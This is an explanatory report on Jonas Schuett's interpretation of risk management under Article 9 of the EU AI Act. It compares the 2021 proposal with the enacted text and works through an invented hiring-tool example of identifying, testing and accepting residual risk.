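# Jonas Schuett's analysis of risk management under Article 9 of the EU AI Act

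## The paper and the law it interprets

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, after the Council of the EU and the European Parliament had negotiated changes. Article 9 requires anyone who supplies an AI system for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applications, to run a risk management system. The supplier has to look for ways the system could harm people, judge how likely and serious each harm is, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

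The legal scholar Jonas Schuett wrote an early and detailed interpretation of Article 9, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022). He went through the article clause by clause while the Act was still a draft, aiming to help suppliers comply and to inform the people revising the draft and writing technical standards for it. In this report, "the 2021 proposal" means the Commission's draft of April 2021, which Schuett mainly interpreted, and "the enacted text" means Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 as it now stands, including amendments from 2026. Article 9 has nine paragraphs in the proposal and ten in the enacted text, so the paragraph numbers do not match.

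### The Act's tiers of risk

The Act sorts AI systems by how dangerous their use is, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI components in robot-assisted surgery, which companies may sell only if the systems meet a set of requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly have transparency duties, and the many remaining systems have almost no duties.

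In *Between risk management and proportionality*, Mahler (2022) doubted that the Act's tiers manage risk and argued that they exist mainly to keep the law proportionate. The 2021 proposal defined AI so broadly that a single set of duties would have burdened harmless software along with the dangerous kind. If Mahler is right, somebody still has to manage the risks after systems are sorted into tiers. For high-risk systems, Article 9 gives that job to the supplier.

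According to *Article 6* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, an AI system is high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants on their personal data remains high-risk.

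Most of the duties fall on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges money. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer (called the "user" in the 2021 proposal). A software company that sells a CV-ranking tool under its own brand is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. An employer that builds such a tool for its own recruiting is both provider and deployer.

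Article 9 is the first of seven articles that set requirements for high-risk systems. The other six cover data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9's opening sentence, which is the same in the 2021 proposal and the enacted text, requires the provider to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. The remaining paragraphs describe a repeated process of finding, judging and reducing risks, set rules on testing, and make special provisions for children and for companies that already have risk management duties under other EU law.

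This wording is general, and the Act relies on harmonised standards to supply the detail. These are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". No harmonised standard on AI risk management existed when Schuett wrote. He suggested that providers use international frameworks, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute, as a rough guide in the meantime, though following these would not give providers the presumption.

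### Publication and method

Schuett posted the paper as a preprint on 3 December 2022, and the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published it on 8 February 2023. The journal version, *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists Schuett's affiliations as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, the Legal Priorities Project in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the law faculty of Goethe University Frankfurt. Schuett now publishes as Jonas Freund and leads the Oxford centre's risk management team, according to the centre's staff profile, *Jonas Freund*.

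In an earlier paper, *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argued that lawmakers should not make a law's scope depend on the term "artificial intelligence", because no existing definition met the most important requirements for a legal one. He said they should instead name the particular techniques, applications and capabilities that create risk. The AI Act keeps a general definition of AI, but its heavy duties depend largely on a list of applications.

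The Article 9 paper is a doctrinal analysis, meaning that it interprets a legal text using the text itself and its legal context, and does not study how companies behave under it. Schuett used the four standard methods of statutory interpretation: wording, system, purpose and drafting history. The wording of the 2021 proposal, for example, provides only that a risk management system "shall be established", without naming who must comply. The system of the Act supplies the answer, because Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting the requirements. Purpose limits which readings are permissible where the wording leaves several open.

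Lawyers normally use drafting history to look back from a finished law to its drafts, but Schuett was writing before the law was finished. He treated the 2021 proposal as the text to interpret and the amendments under discussion in the Council and Parliament as signs of how it might change. He also looked outside EU law for definitions. The proposal did not define "risk", but he thought its risk management process resembled the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on writing safety into product standards. He therefore borrowed the guide's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. He was guessing that the drafters had used the guide as a model, and the enacted definition of risk, in the European Commission's edition, is nearly word for word the same.

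Schuett preferred to publish his analysis too early rather than too late, and he gave three reasons for interpreting a law that might change within months. First, he did not expect Article 9 to change much, since its requirements were vague and he knew of no significant public debate about them. Second, he thought most of the analysis would probably still apply if it did change, especially the part on the provision's purpose. Third, he would welcome some changes. He proposed three himself, on the organisational side of risk management, on checking whether the system works, and on clarifying that it covers risks to individuals, groups and society and not only to the provider.

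The paper also addressed a gap, as Schuett knew of no academic work on Article 9 itself when he wrote the preprint. Mahler had written about the Act's general approach, and the consultancy Deloitte had published a short blog post. By the journal version, Schuett had found one paper that dealt with parts of Article 9.

### What Article 9 is for

The AI Act has two aims, and Schuett read Article 9 in the light of both. The first is economic. The Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market, and a single set of rules spares companies from having to follow a different AI law in each member state. The second is a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The 2021 wording of Article 9 did not mention these interests, so Schuett had to take them from the recitals, the explanatory statements that precede the articles of an EU law. The enacted text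 does mention them, so this part of his analysis proved as robust as he had hoped. In the European Commission's *Article 9*, paragraph 2 refers to risks "to health, safety or fundamental rights", and the matching recital, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65*, gives the same three as the target of the whole process.

Schuett described Article 9 as a backup to the Act's other requirements. A provider can satisfy all of them and still have a system that poses unacceptable risks, so Article 9 requires the provider to look for those remaining risks and take further measures against them.

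A CV-ranking tool might have well-checked training data, complete logs and a recruiter who can overrule it, and most large employers in a region might buy it. An applicant it ranks low for some arbitrary reason may then get no interviews from any of them, whereas before, a second employer might have judged the application differently. None of the other six requirements is aimed at that problem, but on the backup reading the provider should still notice it.

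The enacted text complicates this picture in two ways. First, a new paragraph 3 in the European Commission's edition limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. A harm that comes from many employers buying one product may fall outside that limit, so Article 9 may not work as a backup when a risk is beyond a single provider's control. Second, besides covering risks that the other requirements leave, Article 9 has a role closer to coordinating those requirements than to backing them up, because providers must consider how their measures interact with the requirements and test whether the system meets them.

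Schuett left open whether Article 9 protects individuals or only the public in general. The answer matters because some member states, such as Germany under Section 823(2) of its Civil Code, make it easier for people to claim damages when someone breaks a law that exists to protect people like them. A recital of the 2021 proposal supports the individual reading, since it described the high-risk requirements as a way to reduce risks to users and affected persons. But the requirement to have a risk management system can also be seen as a rule about how a company organises itself, which affects individuals only indirectly. Schuett found a hint of this second view in the Commission's 2022 proposal for a directive on AI liability, which would have eased claims over breaches of many of the high-risk requirements but not of Article 9.

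Neither argument seems decisive, because the recital covers all the requirements together and the omission comes from a different legal instrument. The enacted text's reference to health, safety and fundamental rights slightly strengthens the case for individual protection, though these are also the public interests that the Act protects in general.

### Who and what it covers

A provider outside the EU, for example in California, has to comply with Article 9 if it sells a high-risk system in the EU or if people in the EU use the system's output. The article covers only high-risk systems. Prohibited systems need no risk management because selling them is banned, and systems below the high-risk threshold are exempt. How to treat general-purpose AI was still in dispute when Schuett wrote, and he set it aside.

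Schuett nevertheless advised providers to include their lower-risk systems voluntarily. He argued that a system below the Act's high-risk threshold can still lead to lawsuits or damage a company's reputation, so it makes sense to look at all systems first and then decide which risks need a response. He also argued that most of the cost of a risk management system is probably fixed, so covering more AI systems would add little to it.

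The first reason is the better one, though it appeals to the company's own interests and not to the protective aim of the Act. The second depends on which measures the company takes, because writing policies and training staff are largely fixed costs, while testing costs rise with each system that needs its own tests. Schuett gave no figures. His advice best supports a quick first look at every system. The enacted text already pushes some providers in that direction, since anyone who claims that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk must document that assessment before selling it.

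Legislators have since changed where Article 9 applies, but not its wording. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law. For other regulated products, it can limit how Article 9 applies where existing product law gives at least equivalent protection. A manufacturer of such products can no longer tell from the AI Act alone whether Article 9 applies in full.

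### The timetable

Schuett's expectations about timing were too optimistic. The preprint put entry into force at early 2023 at the soonest, and the journal version moved this to mid-2023. Providers would then have 24 months to comply under the 2021 proposal, or 36 under the Council's amendments. From this he derived a deadline of early 2025, or 2026 on the Council's plan. (The journal version changed the starting date but not the first deadline: 24 months from mid-2023 is mid-2025.)

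The Act in fact arrived more than a year after mid-2023, and the 2026 Regulation then postponed the high-risk rules. The law firm COBALT lists the old and new dates side by side, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates.

| Step | Schuett's journal version | Original date in the Act | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Mid-2023 at the earliest | 1 August 2024 | 1 August 2024 |
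| Article 9 applies to listed uses (Annex III) | Early 2025, or 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9 applies to regulated products (Annex I) | Early 2025, or 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. In the recitals of the amending Regulation, the European Union legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance harder and more expensive than expected. Schuett had warned that the standards might take several years, but he did not foresee that the deadline would move because of them.

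The delay also has a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules do not automatically apply to systems released before the rules take effect. If a provider lawfully releases a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Article 9 will not apply to that tool unless its intended users include public authorities, in which case the provider has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

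## How the paper reads the duty to find, reduce and test for risks

Article 9 requires a "risk management system" but does not define the term. Schuett read it as covering both the process of finding and reducing risks and the testing of the AI system. He relied on a cross-reference in the 2021 proposal, where the paragraph on children refers to paragraphs 1 to 7 as the description of the system. The European Commission's edition of the enacted text still refers to paragraphs 1 to 7, but the addition of a new paragraph 3 moved the rule on when and how to test to paragraph 8. Read literally, that rule is no longer part of the risk management system. This is probably a numbering mistake, and the duty to test applies either way.

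The Act does not define what it means to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. By Schuett's definitions, a provider has established the system once it has written policies, procedures and instructions and the responsible managers have approved them. It has implemented the system when the staff involved know what they have to do and do it. It documents the system by setting it out in an orderly written form that it can show to an authority on request, and maintains it by reviewing it regularly and updating it where necessary.

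"Implemented" is the most demanding of these requirements, because a provider with a full set of approved documents still fails if its engineers ignore them. This matters, since Schuett expected many providers to bring in consultants because they lacked the expertise themselves. The 2021 proposal required regular systematic updating. The enacted text also requires regular systematic review, which brings it closer to Schuett's reading of "maintained".

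### Finding risks

A provider has to work out who will use the system, for what purpose, and how they might misuse it before looking for risks. Article 9 does not list this step, but ISO/IEC Guide 51 starts with it, and Schuett included it because the later steps depend on it. The provider then systematically uses the available information to identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Harm is any adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not prescribe a method, so providers have to choose among existing ones, such as published lists of risk types, databases of past incidents, and scenario analysis.

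Providers must look for known and foreseeable risks. Schuett defines a risk as known if the harm has already happened or is certain to happen. Whether a risk counts as known depends on what the provider could find out with reasonable effort, since otherwise a company could escape the duty by not looking. An incident makes a risk known if it is listed in a public incident database or received wide press coverage. A company that sells a hiring tool therefore cannot claim to be unaware of a bias that newspapers have reported in a competitor's product.

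A risk is foreseeable if it has not yet caused harm but someone can already identify it. This leaves open how long a provider must keep looking for risks. Providers need to know when they may stop, but if the duty ends too early, a company that causes serious harm can excuse itself by arguing that nobody could have foreseen it. Schuett proposed as a rule of thumb that the greater a risk's potential impact, the more effort a provider should put into foreseeing it. It should therefore be very hard for a provider to argue credibly that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable.

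The rule is sensible, but a provider does not know the impact of a risk it has not yet found, so it cannot use that impact to decide how hard to look. It has to start from what it does know, such as how many people the system will affect and what they could lose. On that basis, a hiring tool for hundreds of employers would need a longer search for risks than a tool for one small firm. The rule also sets no point at which a provider can stop looking, so it gives providers less legal certainty than Schuett wanted.

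The enacted text has "reasonably foreseeable" where the 2021 proposal had "foreseeable". The added word fits the effort rule fairly well, because how much searching is reasonable usually depends on what is at stake. But providers can now also argue that they could have foreseen a risk only with an unreasonable amount of work. An authority or court could use the effort rule to answer that argument for severe harms, but it would first have to adopt the rule, which is Schuett's and does not appear in the Act.

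The Council also proposed a more damaging amendment, which would have limited this step to the risks "most likely to occur" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Schuett called this a clarification, but it could have allowed providers to leave out an unlikely catastrophe. The European Commission's edition refers instead to risks that the system "can pose", so it still covers unlikely risks.

The legislators also kept the word "analysis", which Schuett found confusing. Article 9 requires the "identification and analysis" of risks, and in risk management "analysis" normally includes estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. But Article 9 lists estimation as a separate step, so he suggested deleting "analysis" or adjusting the later step. The ambiguity has already led Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) to a different reading. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI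 Act* turns the Act's requirements into practical checks, and its "risk analysis" check includes whether the system is high-risk at all, which a provider has to establish before Article 9 applies. The ambiguity does little harm as long as the provider completes every step, whatever it calls them.

### Estimating risks

Estimation means working out the probability and severity of each harm. Schuett followed Guide 51 in treating probability as dependent on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For a hiring tool, exposure depends on how many qualified people apply, the hazardous event is that one of them scores below the cut-off, and a recruiter who notices the error can still prevent the harm. He mentioned Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link causes to effects and attach probabilities to the links,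 as one possible technique. The next step is evaluation, which means deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

Providers have to estimate risks from the system's intended purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The 2021 proposal defined such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or predictable interaction with other systems. For example, an employer might use a tool built for office jobs to select warehouse staff. Providers do not have to estimate risks from misuse they could not reasonably foresee, unless their monitoring after release shows that it is happening. Schuett defended the exemption because he thought providers should answer only for what they can control. He did not think the exception threatened legal certainty, since providers would then have the data.

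The redrafting has made the treatment of misuse less clear. In the European Commission's edition, the identification step (point (a)) covers only risks from the intended purpose, and the provider must adopt measures against the risks "identified pursuant to point (a)". On their own, these provisions would require a provider to estimate the risks of misuse but not to reduce them. However, paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", and paragraph 2 includes misuse. The wider reading, under which the provider must also reduce the risks of misuse, is better because estimating a risk has little point if the provider doesn't have to act on it.

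### Repeating the process

These steps form a loop, which Schuett modelled on the one in Guide 51. After estimating the risks, the provider decides whether they are acceptable. If they are, it documents the decision and the process is complete. Otherwise, it adopts measures, estimates the residual risk and decides again. It repeats this until the residual risk is acceptable, or abandons the system if the risk cannot be made acceptable.

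Article 9 requires the process to run throughout the system's entire lifecycle but does not set how often the provider must repeat it. Schuett suggested that providers carry out a first round early in development and use the findings to decide what to do next. A provider that found only a few unlikely and minor risks could make later rounds fewer and less thorough. He considered two rounds the minimum, one during development and one before deployment, because a single round would not fit the words "entire lifecycle".

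This minimum of two rounds seems too low for a system that stays in use. Two rounds may be enough to bring a system to market, but both take place before release. The lifecycle continues after release, and a provider can evaluate monitoring data only once customers are using the product, so a tool that stays on sale for years will need at least a third round. Buscemi and colleagues divided risk management into nine parts, four of which concern monitoring after release and reporting incidents.

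### Reducing risks

Article 9 sets out three kinds of measures, in an order that resembles Guide 51's "three-step method" of safe design, protective devices and information for users. The provider must first design and develop the system to eliminate or reduce the risk. If it cannot eliminate the risk, it must add controls where appropriate. It must also give the organisations using the system adequate information and, where appropriate, training.

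Schuett's example is a language model that produces toxic text. The provider could first fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples so that it produces less toxic text. If that is not enough, it could add a safety filter to block toxic output. It would then tell customers what kinds of toxic text still get through. The order makes sense because each later step leaves more of the hazard in place. A filter misses toxic text it doesn't recognise, and customers may not read a warning or act on it.

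The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible", and the enacted text changed this to "in as far as technically feasible". The new wording seems to limit this duty by technical feasibility, not cost, so a provider could not skip a workable design change merely because it was expensive. But the European Commission's edition also requires only "adequate" design and calls for an "appropriate balance" when providers implement the various high-risk requirements. A provider could cite either phrase to argue that cost still matters.

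The legislators dropped a sentence that required providers to tell users about the remaining risks, and now rely on the Act's general rules on information. They kept the duty to consider what knowledge, experience and training the provider can expect the people using the system to have. Schuett saw this duty as a recognition that AI systems always operate in a social setting. For example, a statistical report on error rates might be enough for an engineer, but a recruiter needs to know which applications to read again.

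### Testing

Testing under Article 9 helps the provider choose risk management measures. In the toxic-text example, running the model's output through a program that scores offensive language would show how large the problem is. Testing also checks that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. AI systems often do worse when the conditions of use differ from those in their training data, a problem known as distributional shift. For example, a hiring tool trained on applications from one country may misread those from another.

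The remaining purpose of testing is to check that the system meets the Act's other high-risk requirements. In the preprint, Schuett pointed out that this makes sense only for technical requirements such as accuracy, because there seem to be no metrics for documentation or record-keeping.

Providers must test as appropriate during development, and always before release. This period is shorter than the system's lifecycle, which the rest of the risk management process covers. Providers may still have to test again after release, because Article 9 requires testing to identify suitable measures, and monitoring may reveal a risk that needs new ones.

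The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", such as a maximum share of toxic answers. Schuett thought it was impossible to recommend specific ones because the right choice depends heavily on context and no best practices existed. The 2021 proposal required "preliminarily defined" metrics, which he took to mean provisional ones that a provider might have to replace as knowledge improved. The enacted text uses "prior defined" instead, so the provider must set its metrics before testing.

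The change removes the already weak textual basis for his reading. The German version of the 2021 proposal had *vorab festgelegt*, meaning "defined in advance", so "preliminarily" was probably just poor English. Part of his practical advice still holds, since nothing in Article 9 prevents a provider from choosing better metrics for the next round of tests. But the provider must not look at the results and then pick a threshold that the system meets.

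Article 9 does not specify who must carry out the tests. Schuett expected many providers to outsource at least some of them, and saw no problem with this as long as the provider remained responsible. He explained in the preprint that if the outside company tests badly, the authorities can still fine the provider, which could then only try to recover its losses from that company. The enacted text also allows testing in real-world conditions under separate rules. This provision replaced a paragraph requiring tests to be suitable and no more extensive than necessary, which Schuett had thought added nothing beyond the general principle of proportionality.

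### Vulnerable groups and existing duties

The 2021 proposal required providers to consider specifically whether children were likely to have access to the system or be affected by it. The European Commission's edition requires them to consider whether the system, given its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". This covers more groups but fewer situations, because access alone is no longer enough and the impact has to be harmful. Schuett concluded from the proposal that providers must take special measures to protect children. That goes further than either version, because both only require providers to consider the matter. For a hiring tool, the relevant groups might include 16-year-olds applying for apprenticeships and applicants with disabilities.

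Under the proposal, banks had to make Article 9 part of the risk management that EU banking law already required of them. The enacted text extends this to every provider with internal risk management duties under other EU law, as the Council had suggested, but makes it optional. Schuett's view that Article 9 adds to existing systems rather than replacing them still holds, because a provider that merges the procedures has to meet all the requirements.

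### A hiring tool taken through the loop

The figures in this example are invented. A company sells a tool that scores job applications and proposes which to reject. Recruiters are supposed to check the proposals, but the company foresees that many will approve them without reading them. The company trained the tool on its customers' past hiring decisions, and those customers seldom hired people with gaps in their careers. The hazard is that the tool has learned to give such people lower scores, and the harm is that a qualified applicant loses the chance of a job.

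Before testing, the company chooses its metric, the number of wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants. It will measure this separately for people with and without a career gap and allow no more than 25 in either group. Experienced recruiters who cannot see the tool's scores decide which applicants in the test are qualified. Buscemi and colleagues recommend checking fairness across legally protected groups. A career gap is not itself a protected characteristic, but career gaps are more common among women, so the company should also compare results for women and men.

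The first estimate is far above the threshold, and the company adopts one measure of each kind, testing again after each.

- **Design:** It retrains the tool without information on career gaps. This halves the error rate for people with gaps but does not bring it down to the level of other applicants, because details such as the dates of training courses still give the gaps away.
- **Control:** The tool now makes recruiters open any application just below the cut-off before they can reject it. Applicants can also ask for a second look while the job is still open, which makes a mistake less serious.
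- **Information and training:** The company explains to recruiters which applications the tool tends to misjudge.

| Stage | Wrongful rejections per 1,000, with a career gap | Wrongful rejections per 1,000, without a gap | Severity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any measure | 120 | 40 | 4 |
| After redesign | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| After controls | 30 | 20 | 3 |
| After information and training | 20 | 15 | 3 |

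Both groups are now below 25, but the result is less certain than it looks. If the test included 1,000 qualified applicants with a career gap, 20 wrongful rejections would give a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 31 per 1,000 for the true rate. The company could have addressed this by also deciding in advance how confident it needed to be. The last improvement could also fade, since it depends on recruiters remembering their training, so the company should check it first when it monitors the tool after release.

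The residual risk for people with a career gap is therefore about 20 wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants, at severity 3. If 5,000 such applicants use the tool each year, about 100 of them will wrongly lose the chance of a job, compared with about 600 before the company took any measures.

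## Who decides that a remaining risk is acceptable

The company in the hiring example brought its tool below 25 wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants, but it had chosen that limit itself. Article 9 contains no such figure. It requires that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the provider's measures, "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges. Providers make the first judgement because they are responsible for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems.

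### Schuett's test

Schuett again borrowed his definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which says an acceptable risk is one that people accept in a given context based on society's current values. The provider judges this by weighing the risk against the system's benefits, and the risk is generally acceptable if the benefits "(clearly)" outweigh it. Schuett put the word in brackets himself, which leaves open how far the benefits must outweigh the risk. He also didn't specify whose benefits count. For example, a hiring tool saves employers time, but the applicants it wrongly rejects bear most of the harm.

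Schuett says that providers weighing risks against benefits cannot simply apply their own risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to take, because the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. He also says they cannot use benefits to excuse a missing safeguard. If a required design change would have reduced the risk and the provider did not make it, the remaining risk is not acceptable.

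The provider has to judge each hazard separately and then the overall residual risk. The second judgement matters because small risks add up. Suppose a hiring tool has five independent faults, each of which wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants. A provider might accept any one of these faults, but together they reject about 9.6% of qualified applicants (1 − 0.98⁵), which is much harder to defend.

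Beyond this, Schuett thought providers were "left to their own devices". AI ethics researchers have not settled how fair a system must be, or how to weigh fairness against privacy when checking for bias requires more personal data. He said further guidance was urgently needed.

The preprint was less strict. In it, Schuett did not mention weighing risks against benefits, and wrote that providers "may want to consider their own risk appetite" in addition to the public interests that the Act protects. Until standards arrived, providers could use their own definitions of an acceptable level of risk or popular definitions from others. In the journal version, published two months later, Schuett says that risk appetite cannot settle the matter. The change is an improvement, because the risk a company is willing to take is no guide to the risk that people applying for jobs with its customers should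 have to accept.

### The duty to stop

Schuett concluded that the provider must stop developing and deploying the system if no measure can make the residual risk acceptable. His flowchart of the risk management process has a box marked "Stop" for this case. In a footnote, he conceded that Article 9 does not state this duty explicitly, but called it a logical consequence of the process.

The inference is sound for deployment. Article 16 obliges providers to ensure that their systems meet the high-risk requirements, including that residual risk be acceptable. A system that fails this requirement cannot lawfully go on sale. The German engineering association VDE, which sells consulting on the Act, reaches the same conclusion in *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026). If a provider discovers the problem after release, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall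 the system.

The inference is weaker for development. The enacted text generally exempts research, testing and development before release, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A company whose prototype poses an unacceptable risk can therefore keep working on it to look for a better safeguard.

Paragraph 3 of the enacted Article 9 raises a more serious doubt, because it limits the article to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" (European Commission's edition). Schuett noted, when this limit was still a Council amendment, that it would narrow what providers are responsible for, but he did not connect it with the duty to stop.

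It would be perverse to read Article 9 as excluding risks that a provider cannot reasonably deal with, because the less a provider could do about a danger, the freer it would be to sell the system. Suppose a tool helps a welfare office decide whose benefits to withdraw. The available data barely distinguish fraud from honest mistakes, so the tool wrongly accuses many people, and the provider knows of no reasonable way to make it much more accurate. One could argue that Article 9 does not cover this risk, so the provider would not have to judge it acceptable and would have no duty to stop. A small change of wording helps this argument, since the 2021 proposal covered "any residual risk" from each hazard and the enacted text covers only "the relevant residual risk".

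Paragraph 3 is better read as covering whether the provider can reduce a risk at all, and paragraph 5 as covering whether it has reduced the risk enough. The welfare tool's provider could make the tool flag fewer people, or tell caseworkers how often its flags are wrong. Either step would mitigate the risk, so Article 9 still covers it, and the provider may not release the tool if the remaining risk is unacceptable. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of "mitigated" and also fits paragraph 5, which provides for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.

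On this reading, paragraph 3 still excludes risks that no single provider can do anything useful about, which may include the harm that arises when many employers buy the same hiring tool. Article 82 partly covers these risks. If a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, finds that a system presents a risk even though it complies with the Act, the authority must require the company to remove that risk. But the authority acts only after it has found the problem, whereas the duty to stop that Schuett describes applies before anyone is harmed.

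### How much reduction is enough

A provider needs to know when it may stop reducing a risk before it can ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this was unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard.

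Fraser and Bello y Villarino drew their evidence from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers take cost into account, and the standard's publisher later clarified that Europe did not allow economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put the economics in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI providers to hide their calculations in the same way, which would defeat the aim of trustworthy AI.

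They preferred a reasonableness standard from negligence law, under which a provider weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and any loss of usefulness. Lower speed limits, for instance, prevent accidents but also make cars less useful. To keep companies from resolving every doubt in their own favour, they suggested the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test, which generally excuses a provider from a measure only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

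An invented cost shows how these tests differ. The controls in the hiring example spared about 150 applicants with career gaps a wrongful rejection each year. If the controls cost €300,000 a year, each avoided rejection costs €2,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the provider must adopt them only if a lost chance of a job is worth more than €2,000. Under ALARP, if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the provider must adopt them once the loss is worth about €670. Under the original "as far as possible" test, on the Commission's strict interpretation, the provider must adopt them whatever they cost. Nobody has set an official value on a lost chance of a job, so a provider using the cost-benefit test or ALARP has to choose one.

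The strongest argument for a strict rule is that the company pays for a precaution, while other people suffer if it is missing. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged this, and also that engineers are poorly placed to make value judgements about rights, so they proposed involving regulators and affected groups. The Parliament's amendments would have partly done this. They would have required risks to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant, and required providers to weigh their measures against the system's benefits.

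The enacted Article 9 contains none of those three proposals, but it does include the Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this phrase would be workable only if other references to reasonableness softened it. Some such references remain, including the word "reasonably" in paragraph 3 and the requirement that measures be "appropriate and targeted". Providers can therefore argue from the text that cost matters, but the article doesn't specify how much weight it should have.

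Legal scholars differ on how to judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Göhsl (2025), in *Risk Management under the AI Act*, defends the ordinary cost-benefit test, arguing that a stricter one would make providers spend more on precautions than they are worth and discourage useful systems. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the enacted text as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Teichmann adds that the acceptable level should fall over time, so a bias that providers once had to tolerate is no longer acceptable once researchers find a practical way to remove it.

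Teichmann's reading is closer to the Act's protective purpose, but it is hard to square with the words "technically feasible", which are stricter than "reasonably practicable". The general EU principle of proportionality and the "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4 give it some support. ALARP does not fully settle which risks are acceptable, because a grave risk may be ruinously expensive to reduce. That expense excuses the provider from reducing the risk further but does not make the risk tolerable. Teichmann accepts that a system with such a risk should not be deployed, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino also accept that a risk may stay too high after every possible reduction.

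### Whether benefits count

Schuett's test depends on benefits, but the enacted Article 9 does not mention them. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. By contrast, EU medical device law expressly allows a manufacturer to accept a risk that the benefits to patients outweigh. An opaque diagnostic system that is more accurate than a transparent one might be acceptable under that law, but Ebers finds it unclear whether it would be under the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission to consider benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list, so their omission from Article 9 looks less like an oversight.

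If Ebers is right about the text, Schuett described a sensible procedure that the law does not contain. The best reply is that the word "acceptable" makes little sense without some reason for accepting a risk. People accept the dangers of surgery to cure a disease, but would not accept the same dangers for a cosmetic gain. Göhsl adds that supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims, and proposes a second step after the cost-benefit test, in which the provider weighs the residual risk against the system's usefulness to society. This step could also count against a system, since less risk would be acceptable in a tool that decides staff bonuses than in one that detects tumours.

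That reply works better for safety than for fundamental rights. Ebers points out that conduct either violates a right or does not, whereas risk analysis uses degrees and averages across a population. A large benefit to employers cannot make unlawful discrimination lawful. The provider therefore has to rule out outcomes that other law forbids before it does the weighing Schuett describes. In the hiring example, the company would first have to check whether its remaining errors amount to unlawful discrimination against women, who have more career gaps than men. It can ask whether the benefits justify the 20 wrongful rejections per 1,000 only after ruling that out.

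### Reviewing the decision or its result

A regulator usually examines an acceptability decision after something has gone wrong. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was and to judge the earlier decision more harshly. Göhsl fears that authorities and courts will therefore punish careful providers for bad luck, and that providers will respond by abandoning useful systems.

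His remedy comes from company law. Under the business judgment rule, a court considers whether a manager acted in good faith and on adequate information, not whether the decision turned out well. Applying the rule to Article 9 would mean checking how the provider gathered evidence, why it chose its measures of fairness, and whether it documented the trade-offs. A provider that tried ten measures and reported only the one that made its system look fair would fail the good-faith test.

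Göhsl recognises a weakness in the analogy. The rule protects managers who take risks on behalf of their own company and was not designed for legal duties towards outsiders. Unlike shareholders, a rejected applicant did not choose to invest and does not share in the profits. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, which a well-documented decision does not guarantee.

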